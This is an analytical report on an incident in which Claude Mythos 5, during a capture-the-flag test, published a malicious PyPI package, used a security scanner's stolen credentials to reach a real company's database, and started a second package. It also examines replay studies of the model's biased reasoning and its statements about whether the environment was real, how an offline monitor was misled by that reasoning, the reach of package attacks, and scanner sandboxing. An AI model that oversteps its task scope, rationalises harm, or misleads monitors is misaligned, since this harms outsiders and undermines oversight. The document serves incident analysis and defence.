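The model, Claude Mythos 5, was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information (the "flag"). Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, supplied the exercise. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other about how the test machines were set up. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic ran the model without the safeguards that block hacking in its released products, as it usually does when testing a model's capabilities.

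Inside the exercise, the model found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers. One step was to install mlflow-ui from PyPI, but no package of that name existed there. Anthropic adds in its September assessment that, according to the document, one of the company's simulated users would install the package periodically. Anyone who registered the name could therefore expect to run code on that user's machine, much as Birsan had done by registering companies' internal package names.

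Anthropic considers it plausible that the designers intended this solution, but is unsure. In a sealed exercise, the solution would have worked only with an imitation of PyPI, but this model could reach the real one.

### Getting an account

The run lasted 1,881 actions, where an action is one command or other tool use. The model settled on its plan around the 70th action and published the package around the 1,400th, so it spent about 70% of the run becoming able to upload.

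PyPI required an email address, and the model thought it needed a phone number to get one. It looked for a free number, then tried credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency so it could pay for one. None of this worked. Eventually the model found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

PyPI's checks probably delayed the model by several hours, since each run in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A delay like that might well discourage a person who wanted to publish one obscure package, but it matters less to an agent that keeps trying until its session ends. A list of blocked email services also fails as soon as the agent finds one that isn't on it.

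Anthropic thinks that a human player who had to go to this much trouble would probably have realised that PyPI was real. That seems right, since few exercises require players to find money for a phone number.

### Eighteen minutes on a Saturday

Anthropic did not disclose the incident's date, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) uses 30 July, the day of Anthropic's first report. Public records give the actual date and most of the timeline. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, describes finding the project in PyPI's change log. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), the package's entry in a public database, gives further times and credits the original malware record to a contributor called kam193.

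| Time on 18 July (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11:27:28 | PyPI logs the creation of mlflow-ui | Hakan |
| 11:43:51 | Publication time of the malware record | OSV |
| By about 11:45 | PyPI quarantines the project | Hakan |
| 11:47:23 | Last change to kam193's record, which lists three versions | OSV |
| 12:22:37 | A shared malware database imports the record | OSV |

The exposure time was therefore no more than 18 minutes, compared with about two and a half hours for LiteLLM in March. Because owners cannot change a quarantined project, the model must have published all three versions within those 18 minutes. 18 July was a Saturday, and two years earlier a weekend report could have waited days for an administrator. The malware record reached the shared database more than half an hour after the quarantine, too late to protect anyone who relied on that database.

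Anthropic gives longer times. In July it said the package was available for roughly an hour. On 9 September it said PyPI had removed the package after about 90 minutes, and the next day it corrected this to less than an hour. The corrected figure is compatible with PyPI's log. The remaining difference is most likely because Anthropic measured the time until PyPI deleted the package, while the log shows when PyPI quarantined it, which stopped people installing it. The time to quarantine is the better measure of how long other people were at risk.

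Hakan found 19 downloads by pip that day, while Anthropic counted 15 systems that ran the package. A scanner that fetched two of the three versions would count as two downloads but one system, and some downloads may not have led to an installation. Anthropic presumably identified the 15 systems from data the package sent back, in which case it would have missed any sandbox that ran the code without outbound network access. The count of 19 excludes downloads by mirrors and by scanners that don't use pip. Still, the two figures are close enough to suggest that most of the machines that fetched the package with pip also ran it.

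The package claimed to come from MLflow, a real machine-learning project whose own package had 778,243 pip downloads that day. Hakan suggests that if 1% of those downloads had been of the fake package, it would have stolen about 7,800 credentials within a day. That estimate is too high because PyPI blocked the fake package after 18 minutes. At that day's average rate, people downloaded the real package fewer than 10,000 times in 18 minutes, and 1% of that is under 100. There is also no sign that anyone confused the two, since the machines that ran mlflow-ui all seem to have been scanners.

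### Who caught the package

According to Anthropic's July report, PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically, but two Austrian newspapers credit a person. Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity expert from Vienna discovered the malware and warned about it, and Hakan's article in Der Standard credits someone from Vienna with stopping it.

Both accounts can be true. The expert could have sent a report that triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine, as happened with Telnyx in March. The expert in Vienna is probably kam193, although the database gives only the user name. The timing fits, because kam193's record dates from a minute or two before the quarantine. If one report was not enough to trigger the quarantine, somebody else must have reported the package too.

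Heute exaggerated considerably in its headline that the expert prevented a "digital inferno", since the package had 19 pip downloads. But the quick response mattered, because the model was publishing a new version about every six minutes, and each additional scanner that ran one might have had credentials to steal.

Other defenders took longer to record the package. Amazon Inspector, Amazon's security scanning service, added its findings to this database on 28 July, ten days after the quarantine and one day after Anthropic began to notify the affected organisations. It may have detected the package earlier without reporting it here.

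None of these early reports identified who had made mlflow-ui, and Anthropic did not name the package in July. The connection became known through an online group for people looking for traces of AI agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who had been the first to notice probable AI-agent uploads on RubyGems, ran the group. On 6 September a member called Boyd posted a document, written about a month earlier, that identified mlflow-ui as the package in Anthropic's report.

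Hakan checked this against the public data and found a short-lived package with few downloads. Many malicious packages fit that description, so that alone was weak confirmation. But the number of versions also matches Anthropic's account, and a version of kam193's record that the database imported on 9 September attributes the package to Anthropic's agent.

### Why the scanner leaked its credentials

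The package ran as soon as somebody installed it. According to OSV, it collected information about the machine, including its environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and access keys. It then fetched a second program that looked for databases. Anthropic has not said where the security company kept the leaked credentials, but the environment variables are an obvious possibility.

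In July, Anthropic believed that the company's scanner "treated PyPI packages as safe to install". By September, Anthropic believed that all fifteen systems belonged to security vendors that were deliberately installing new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since a vendor that does this is not assuming that the packages are safe.

The sandbox may have protected the machine but still held real credentials, perhaps because the scanner needed them to store its results. A sandbox built only to protect its host from damage would not keep credentials from leaking. Alternatively, the vendor may have installed the package in a preparatory step outside the sandbox. Both explanations are guesses, and Anthropic also presents its own explanations as beliefs.

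The vendor could settle the question, but Anthropic has not named it, and the vendor does not seem to have published its own account. In *Anthropic Incident*, a post on StepSecurity's blog, Sharma (2026) rules out StepSecurity, the firm that had noticed the tj-actions attack. He says Anthropic confirmed in writing that the firm was not among the affected organisations. He also says its test machines hold no production credentials, so a package that searches them finds nothing worth stealing.

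Sharma thinks the fifteen systems installed the package because it was on PyPI, and he warns that ordinary companies' builds are exposed in the same way. StepSecurity sells products to protect those builds. The warning may be sound, but this incident provides little evidence for it if Anthropic is right that all fifteen systems were scanners. No ordinary build is known to have installed mlflow-ui.

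The vendor may not have noticed the theft. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations affected by its July incidents on 27 July, nine days after the upload. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. The vendor was either one of those two or the third, which Anthropic was still trying to reach. As in the Nx attack, the stolen credentials may have kept working after the quarantine, until the vendor replaced them.

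The second stage is known to have reached one company. Anthropic considered the effects of another of its incidents more serious. In that incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. However, Anthropic is more worried by Mythos 5's conduct.

### How the model explained the scanners

When machines began to install the package, the model recognised them as scanners that analyse PyPI uploads. It concluded that they were scripted actors in a realistic simulation. The vendor had no part in the fictional scenario, but the model treated the vendor's credentials as usable in the exercise.

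More than 1,300 actions earlier, the model had nearly realised that it was on the real internet. At action 81 it remarked that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it recognised that publishing there could be a real attack, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation after all.

The model had poor reasons for concluding that the environment was simulated. It did not recognise the certificate authorities for its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof of a simulation, but a correct date can look wrong to a model because its training data ends before people use the model. It never tested systematically whether the environment was real.

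After using the vendor's credentials, the model started on a second malicious package, but the session timed out before the model could publish it.

### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents mainly an operational failure, largely accepting the model's account that the registry was simulated. It added that the effort the model put into publishing the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

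On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but added two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. It also acknowledges that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs when its only evidence was the model's own account.

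Most of the new evidence comes from replays, in which researchers cut off the record of the run at a chosen point, sometimes edited it, and let the model continue from there. They also showed parts of the record to separate copies of the model.

In one test, they showed these copies each tool output from the run separately, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

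The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly but counted only the model's unprompted statements during the run. Even excluding the outputs on which the model took no position, though, it recognised under 2% of the rest as real. Evidently the model could read the evidence correctly, but something about the course of the run stopped it from doing so.

Researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. By then the model had gathered more evidence that PyPI was real, so the share should have risen.

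The strongest evidence against the July explanation comes from replays of the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without those signs. If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

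The model's belief about the host did affect its behavior when the evidence was unambiguous. In replays where researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model seems to have needed certainty before it would stop, when a reasonable chance of harming strangers should have been enough.

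In another set of replays, researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. This works best when the reminder is the last thing the model has read:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic had suggested in July that the model would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly defined the scope of the exercise. That may still be true of a rule given at the start, before the model has a plan to continue. But a reminder that loses more than half its effect in three turns offers little protection in a run of 1,881 actions.

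It is less clear whether the model was being dishonest. When researchers described a follow-up question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers in which the model admitted possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity detected signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive, partly because such tools can produce false results. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

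Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give another reason to doubt that the false statement about internet access fully explains the model's behaviour. The institute deliberately gave the same model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

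The September explanation is better, but it doesn't make the July explanation wrong about containment. Anthropic still believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The failure to isolate them gave the model access to PyPI, and the model's recklessness led it to continue despite the warning signs.

### Whether other models would do the same

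Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than in its first review. It had already identified a fourth incident, from January 2026, in August, and the larger search found no others of similar severity. Of the four, only the mlflow-ui incident involved publishing a package.

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that a model could not complete within the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. "Severely harmful" also covers faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into somebody else's system, so these are not rates of publishing malware. The percentages are also a poor guide to real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was fake. Still,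 the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is large enough to suggest an improvement.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now thinks that leaving out some training tasks was a mistake and probably made the model more likely to misbehave. These tasks, which were early versions, were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for accepting this. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

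### Which monitors would have caught it

Anthropic acknowledged in July that monitoring the exercise in real time could have revealed the problem sooner. For the September assessment, it ran several of its monitors on the record of the incident to see what they would have done.

The worst result came from an offline monitor, which uses another Claude model to check transcripts for sabotage or unusual recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Much the same reasoning had led Anthropic's staff to a milder verdict in July, so the monitor was not unusually easy to mislead.

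Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because Anthropic put them in place after the incidents and tested them on cases it already knew about. An older safeguard, the monitor that checks actions in Claude Code's automatic mode, would have blocked 66% of what Mythos 5 did. In a few replays, the model often tried something similar after being blocked, and the monitor blocked it again.

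The classifiers that prevent customers from using Claude for hacking would have stopped the run. They flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they also react to the exercise's instructions, so a hacking test could not begin with them switched on. Developers testing how well a model can hack therefore have to leave out some of the safeguards most likely to stop the model, and rely more on containment and on monitors that can tell the exercise from a real attack.

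### METR's investigation

Nearly all of the analysis of the model's conduct comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the conclusions. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents independently. METR can read transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and interview employees, whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

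*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review from October, relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and note that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic has published the 1,022-page transcript of the mlflow-ui run, so outsiders can also examine the evidence. Hakan says readers can skip the parts where the model is writing code.

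## Estimating how far an agent-made package can reach

Fifteen systems ran mlflow-ui in July 2026, while the malicious LiteLLM versions from March were downloaded more than 119,000 times. Popularity explains most of the difference, but the two packages also stayed available for different lengths of time and ran on different kinds of machine. A short formula separates these factors.

### The formula

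For one class of consumer, such as CI jobs or developers' laptops,

reach = installs per minute × minutes of exposure × share of installs that run the harmful code

The total is the sum over all classes. Harm from theft also depends on the share of those systems that hold credentials an attacker can use. Second-stage reach is the number of systems that lose usable credentials, multiplied by the average number of further systems or packages that each system's credentials give access to.

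Scanners need their own term because they don't install a package at a steady rate. They see a new version in the registry's feed, fetch it, and usually have no reason to come back. However obscure the name, they add a roughly fixed number of executions:

reach ≈ *S* + *r* × *T* × *e*

Here *S* is the number of scanning systems that run the package, *r* is everyone else's installs per minute, *T* is the exposure time in minutes, and *e* is the share of those installs that run the code.

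Most packages may have almost no downloads except automated ones. Mirrors and analysis bots download everything, so *SpellBound* (2020), a study of misspelled package names, assumes that a package with fewer than 350 downloads a week may never have had a real user. About 93% of PyPI packages and 94% of npm packages fell below that level. Those figures are six years old, and the right threshold today is probably higher.

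Download logs are a poor way to separate *S* from *r*. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment on whether a project's apparent popularity attracts downloads, excludes installers known to be bots and treats the rest as human. This filter excludes Bandersnatch but not a scanner that uses pip, so it would have counted all 19 pip downloads of mlflow-ui as human.

The execution share, *e*, is easier to estimate. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of malicious packages attacked during installation and another 4.2% on import, so *e* is usually close to one for machines that install a package. A scanner that only reads the files adds nothing to *S*.

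### An unknown name

With mlflow-ui, *r* was close to zero. Anthropic believes all fifteen systems were security vendors' scanners, so *S* accounts for the whole reach.

Halving the exposure time from 18 minutes to nine would probably have prevented few downloads, because scanners download a package soon after it appears in the feed. Nineteen pip downloads in 18 minutes would come to 1,520 a day at that rate. But the 219 malicious packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* averaged only 180 downloads each in three months, which suggests that downloads surge briefly and then nearly stop.

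Nobody has published the times of the fifteen executions, though, and the model uploaded three versions in those 18 minutes. If every scanner had fetched every version with pip, there would have been 45 downloads, but most seem to have fetched just one version. An earlier quarantine might therefore have prevented the executions by scanners that fetched the last version, perhaps a third of the total.

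### A popular library

LiteLLM was downloaded 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute. Automated downloads by scanners, at the level Tenable measured, would make up only about 0.2% of that total, so the package's reach depends mostly on its install rate multiplied by its exposure time.

Downloads slowed during the exposure. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, Willison reported, or about 1,020 a minute. That leaves roughly 72,000 for the other 106 minutes, or 680 a minute. On those figures, a quarantine after 76 minutes, half the actual exposure time, would have prevented 43% of the downloads. At a steady rate, it would have prevented half, or about 59,500. The rate may have fallen because company caches had filled up or because people had begun to warn each other.

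Most of the downloads were of version 1.82.8, the more dangerous one because its malicious code ran whenever Python started. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* dates its upload to 10:52 UTC, 13 minutes after the first malicious upload. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 91% of them came after 10:52, and an installer looking for the newest version would have taken 1.82.8. Fewer than 119,000 systems may have run the malicious code, but repeated installs by the same projects are a better reason to think so than the possibility that the code was installed and never ran.

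FutureSearch also warns that its list of 2,337 dependent packages includes only those that depend on LiteLLM directly, so the real number of exposed packages is larger. This limit doesn't affect the download count, because a machine that gets LiteLLM through other packages still downloads it, unless it has a cached copy.

The share of systems with usable credentials is much less certain. According to LiteLLM, the malware looked for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the contents of environment variables, and most developers' machines hold at least one of these. But in the tj-actions attack, only about a third of the repositories that ran the malicious code leaked secrets, and most of those secrets expired quickly. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, cites an August report on the LiteLLM attack as proof that the attackers collected far more secrets than many teams had assumed.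 Those secrets could have come from many machines or from fewer machines that each held dozens.

### A package that republishes itself

When malware publishes itself through its victims' accounts, most of its reach comes from the packages it infects that way. The November 2025 wave of the Shai-Hulud worm grew from 37 packages to 796. Those packages had over 20 million combined weekly downloads, or about 119,000 an hour. If 40–50% of installs took the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, the worm could have reached 50,000 to 60,000 installs an hour. This is an upper limit because the 796 packages were not all infected at once.

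Halving the exposure time has a larger effect here because it applies in every round of spreading. If each infected package is available for half as long, about half as many people with publishing credentials install it, and the multiplication factor falls by about half. The table shows the effect for the possible numbers of rounds in the November wave.

| Rounds of spreading | Multiplication factor | Total packages if the factor halves | Reduction from 796 |
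|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | About 264 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.3 | About 189 | 76% |
| 4 | 1.8 | About 148 | 81% |

With four rounds, the halved factor is below one, so the outbreak would have died out by itself. The calculation is crude because a few accounts with many packages can drive a worm, and a quarantine prevents much less spread if it comes after the worm has reached those accounts.

Other npm attacks show how much the second stage can add. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts 1,654 established npm packages that attackers had compromised in 33 incidents since April 2023. Sixteen incidents involved one package each. The other 17 were waves, in which at least three packages were compromised in close succession, and they averaged about 96 packages each. Counts of the damage beyond the registry are rougher. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased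 73% in 2025* (2026) cites a ReversingLabs estimate that Shai-Hulud's two waves in 2025 exposed 25,000 GitHub repositories.

The formula for harm leaves out destroyed data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a fallback in the November worm that erased a user's files if the worm could neither spread nor send out what it had found. This put machines with nothing worth stealing at risk. It is unclear how often the fallback ran.

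None of the agent-made packages described so far republished itself, so their multiplication factor was zero. But the agents on RubyGems tried to steal publishing keys, which a worm needs in order to spread.

### How long harmful packages stay up

When a popular package is hijacked, the malicious release is now usually removed within hours. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials, and found that the 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. At least 36 were offline within a day. Datadog Security Labs says the axios attack took about three hours to discover. In the Nx attack, the attacker kept access for another hour after the packages were removed.

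New packages with unfamiliar names may have fewer people watching them. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. Those times presumably start when somebody reports a package, so users were exposed for longer. For LiteLLM, 79 minutes passed before the first report.

Removing a package also doesn't always end the exposure. Go programmers often get packages through a proxy that keeps its own copies of code from GitHub. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious packages could remain available there after their GitHub repositories had disappeared, and identified at least 1,577 items that had entered the proxy's distribution path before then. For those packages, *T* should run until the proxy stops serving the copy.

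### One leaking scanner in fifteen

One of the fifteen scanners (7%) exposed credentials that the model could use. With so few scanners, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 32%.

The lower end is the leak rate at which fifteen scanners would have a 2.5% chance of producing at least one leak. The upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of producing one or none. Any rate between the two is reasonably compatible with what happened. The chance of at least one leak from a package that fifteen scanners run could therefore be anywhere from 2.5% to over 99%.

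Even this wide interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the fifteen systems as independent, random draws from the world's scanners. Several may belong to the same vendor or share the same faulty set-up, which would mean there were effectively fewer than fifteen observations.

The sample also probably excludes the best-protected scanners, since Anthropic would not have seen any without outbound network access. This makes the leak rate look too high. But the count of one includes only credentials that the model noticed and used before its session ended. Other scanners may have exposed credentials that it ignored, which would make the rate look too low.

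The largest problem is that Anthropic might not have reported the package if all fifteen scanners had been sealed. It searched for runs in which Claude had reached the internet, but in all three incidents it reported, the model had also gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. If the sample includes only packages that led to a leak, one leak in fifteen is what a very low leak rate would produce, so the lower limit of 0.2% no longer holds.

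The incident shows that at least one professional scanner leaked credentials in July 2026. Estimating how common the problem is would require testing a harmless package on many vendors' scanners, including those that send nothing back.

### The 7,800 credentials that nobody lost

Hakan's figure of about 7,800 stolen credentials is 1% of the real mlflow package's 778,243 downloads that day. It relies on three assumptions that the evidence doesn't support: that the fake package was available for a full day, that people confused the two packages 1% of the time, and that each download of the fake yielded one stolen credential.

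With only 18 minutes of exposure, or about 9,700 downloads of the real package, the figure falls to 97.

Hakan offers the 1% as a supposition, without evidence. The fake package had 19 pip downloads, so even if all of them came from people who wanted the real package, the rate of confusion would have been 0.2%. Scanners seem to have made most or all of those downloads, so the true rate was probably far lower. Eighteen minutes on a Saturday is a small sample, but a 1% rate should have produced about five times as many downloads.

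The 1% is also doubtful for a more general reason, which is that automated requests probably make up a large part of the 778,243. CI jobs and other packages' dependency lists request mlflow by its exact name, which was entered once and is reused each time, so repeated requests don't introduce new mistakes. People can still get the name wrong, especially because the command that starts MLflow's web interface is "mlflow ui", but they type only a small part of what pip downloads.

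The number of credentials a package steals can be higher or lower than its download count. One project's CI jobs might download the package fifty times and lose the same token each time, and many machines would have no usable credentials. A single developer's laptop, however, can hold dozens of secrets. Most of the secrets that GitGuardian found after the Shai-Hulud attack no longer worked. If a package with 97 stray downloads had stolen anything, the number of credentials could have been well above or below 97.

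### Do scanners amplify the harm or contain it?

Scanners arguably amplified the harm. The only known intended victim was a simulated user at a fictional company. Without scanners, mlflow-ui might never have run outside the exercise, and the model would not have obtained the credentials that opened a real company's database. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the model neither reached these systems nor knew of them. An AI developer that lists only the systems its agent can contact will miss any system that downloads what the agent has published.

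The argument for containment, which PyPI (2024) gave when it introduced quarantine, is that the longer a malicious project stays public, the more people may install it. Somebody created a malware record for mlflow-ui about 16 minutes after the project appeared, and the quarantine followed almost at once. In a 37-day scanning trial, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) checked 91,949 packages on PyPI and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with only two false alarms a day for people to review.

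*Hobby hunter notes* (2024), written by a volunteer who hunts for malicious packages and published by CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, makes a stronger claim. It calls attackers' chances of compromising real systems through crude, obscure packages "slim to negligible", partly because PyPI sometimes removes them within minutes. That was a reasonable view of the risk to ordinary users, but the security company's database that Mythos 5 entered was also a real system.

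The formula gives a rough break-even point. Suppose that without scanners the package had stayed up for 67 days, the median that Ohm and colleagues found for malicious packages from 2015 to 2019. Scanners caused 15 executions. They would have prevented the same number if ordinary users had installed the package 15 times in those 67 days, or about once every four and a half days. If users install a package more often than that, scanning reduces the total number of executions.

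Thefts matter more than executions, and one scanner lost usable credentials. If a third of ordinary users' machines would also have lost usable credentials, the same share as in the tj-actions attack, three installs in 67 days, or about one every 22 days, would have caused as much theft. This estimate uses an old median and a share taken from a different kind of machine, so the true break-even point could easily be several times higher or lower.

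If every scanner is sealed, scanning causes no thefts and is worthwhile if it prevents even one ordinary install. If some scanners leak, whether scanning is worthwhile depends on the package's name. Scanning a package whose name no real user would ever install can only add harm, but nobody can be sure in advance that a name is that obscure. For LiteLLM, each minute by which a scanner shortens the exposure prevents hundreds of downloads, which would outweigh the harm from a few leaking scanners.

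In this incident, scanners amplified the known harm. The harm they prevented is hypothetical, but two or three mistaken installs over two months seem quite possible for a package that posed as part of MLflow. The case for scanning in general is much stronger than the case for having fifteen systems run every package. Only the first few credible reports shorten the exposure time, while every scanner adds another machine that might leak. Extra scanners have some value because different scanners catch different malware, but a vendor that finds a package ten days after its quarantine protects very few people.

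### What agents change

An agent can upload many packages, but its reach doesn't grow in proportion to their number. If fifteen scanners each run 2,000 packages, that makes 30,000 executions on the same fifteen systems. The first package that checks the right place will find any leak in a scanner's isolation, and a scanner with no leaks should contain all 2,000. Varied packages add more risk than identical ones, because each new version can try something the last one didn't.

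A large volume of uploads does more harm by occupying the people who review packages. According to Security Boulevard, ReversingLabs detected 891 instances of malware on PyPI in 2025. OpenAI's agents uploaded more than twice that number of packages to RubyGems in two days. While reviewers deal with a flood like that, every other malicious package on the registry can stay available longer, including those from human attackers. Human attackers can also flood a registry. CERT.at describes a March 2024 campaign that put over 500 packages on PyPI in about a day and a half, most of them after PyPI removed the first.

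PyPI was receiving 700 to 800 new projects a day by spring 2026, about twice the average for 2025, so reviewers had about twice as many to deal with. The figure doesn't show how many came from AI agents.

A quarantine is less effective against the second stage when the agent works quickly. In Anthropic's timeline, the model published mlflow-ui at roughly actions 1,395 to 1,450, then harvested and used credentials at actions 1,456 to 1,560. If the first range covers the 18 minutes before the quarantine, the model took about 20 seconds per action. At that pace, it would have finished using the stolen credentials within an hour of its first upload. The quarantine stopped new installs but could not retrieve a password the package had already sent. Halving the exposure time would have helped only if it had prevented the leak, which came from a single scanner.

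A person might give up after a registry removes an obscure package, but Mythos 5 prepared another. If an agent uploads a replacement after every removal, the relevant *T* is the total exposure time across all the uploads, and scanners run the code again after each upload.

Agents can also raise the install rate. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents follow setup instructions without questioning the package names in them. As a result, *r* may no longer be close to zero for a name that appears in one forgotten document.

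## Safer scanning of untrusted packages

A scanner can run hostile packages safely if it holds no real credentials or data for them to steal. Most of the necessary controls are cheap, and several operators have published designs that use them. The table shows how well each control would have worked against the July 2026 leak, assuming that the package read real credentials inside the vendor's sandbox and the model then used them from another machine. That assumption fits Anthropic's account, but the vendor has not confirmed it.

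| Control | Main cost | Would it have stopped the July leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis first | Misses behaviour that appears only at run time | Only if a bad static result ended the scan |
| Fresh virtual machine for each package | A second or two of start-up time, some memory | No |
| No real credentials within the package's reach | Reworking how the scanner gets jobs and saves results | Yes |
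| Separate account and network | A second set of infrastructure to run | Yes, if nothing in that account could open production systems |
| One-way channel for results | A recorder outside the sandbox | Yes, if saving results was the reason the credentials were there |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | More credentials to issue and track | Narrow ones, yes; short-lived ones, perhaps not |
| Decoy credentials | Upkeep, and someone to answer the alarm | No, but they would probably have revealed it |
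| Blocked egress | Hides later stages of an attack | Yes |

### Choosing which packages to run

Operators don't have to run every package. npm and PyPI together publish close to 100,000 packages a day, according to Trickest's *What It Takes to Scan Half a Million Packages a Day*. Trickest, which sells security automation tools, applies static checks to all of them and gives an AI agent only the cases those checks can't settle. The static checks have handled more than 3,000 packages a minute, while the whole process handles about 350 a minute on 200 machines.

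GuardDog, a free scanner from Datadog, never runs the packages it examines. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) explains that GuardDog looks for capabilities, such as making network connections, and for warning signs, such as the names of files that usually hold passwords. It then scores the package out of ten, partly on whether the code contains every stage of an attack. The malicious LiteLLM 1.82.7 scored ten, but this is weak evidence because the developers had the sample when they wrote the current rules.

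A good static scanner might well have flagged mlflow-ui, which read environment variables and downloaded a second program. But many operators use static analysis to decide which packages to run, so they would have run mlflow-ui because it looked suspicious. Static analysis greatly reduces the number of executions, but the packages that still run are the dangerous ones. To avoid running them, an operator has to treat a high static score as enough to judge a package malicious, and lose whatever a run would have added.

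Static analysis also carries some risk. People have reported flaws in GuardDog that could have let a specially built package read files or run commands on the scanning machine. The VirusTotal case of 2022 began with a similar flaw. GuardDog now unpacks and scans packages inside a sandbox with restricted network and file access.

### What isolation does and doesn't protect

The developers of gVisor, the sandbox that Package Analysis uses, say that "Containers are not a sandbox". A container shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and network connections. If the kernel has a flaw, a package may be able to use it to take over the host.

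gVisor puts a kernel of its own, written as an ordinary program, between the package and the host. When the package asks to open a file, gVisor handles the request itself and makes only a small set of requests to the host. A virtual machine instead gives the package a complete operating system on simulated hardware. That sounds safer, but gVisor's *Security Model* points out that the code simulating the hardware can have flaws too.

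Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* compares sandbox overhead on Google's own service. A gVisor sandbox starts in under 0.2 seconds. A microVM, a slimmed-down virtual machine, takes one to two seconds and uses a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory on top of what the package needs. At two seconds each, starting a microVM for all 100,000 daily releases would take about 56 machine-hours a day, which could be spread across two or three machines. Start-up time is therefore a poor reason to reuse a sandbox, and reuse lets one package leave behind something that affects the next. Sharma says StepSecurity creates a new sandbox for every package and destroys the sandbox after the analysis.

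None of these would have prevented the July leak. A package inside gVisor or a virtual machine can still read the files there and open network connections, because ordinary software needs to do both. If the sandbox contains a password, the package can read it and send it out without attacking the kernel or escaping the sandbox.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

Credentials usually get into a sandbox in one of three ways. A process passes its environment variables to the programs it starts, so a scanner that doesn't remove credentials from those variables exposes them to the package. An operator may share a folder with the sandbox and forget that it contains a key. The metadata service, an internal address on cloud machines, can also give temporary credentials to any program that requests them, and this route is the easiest to overlook.

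On Google's service, a package running in gVisor cannot reach the machine's metadata by default, but one running in a microVM can unless the operator adds a network rule. An operator who switched to microVMs for stronger isolation could therefore expose credentials that gVisor had protected.

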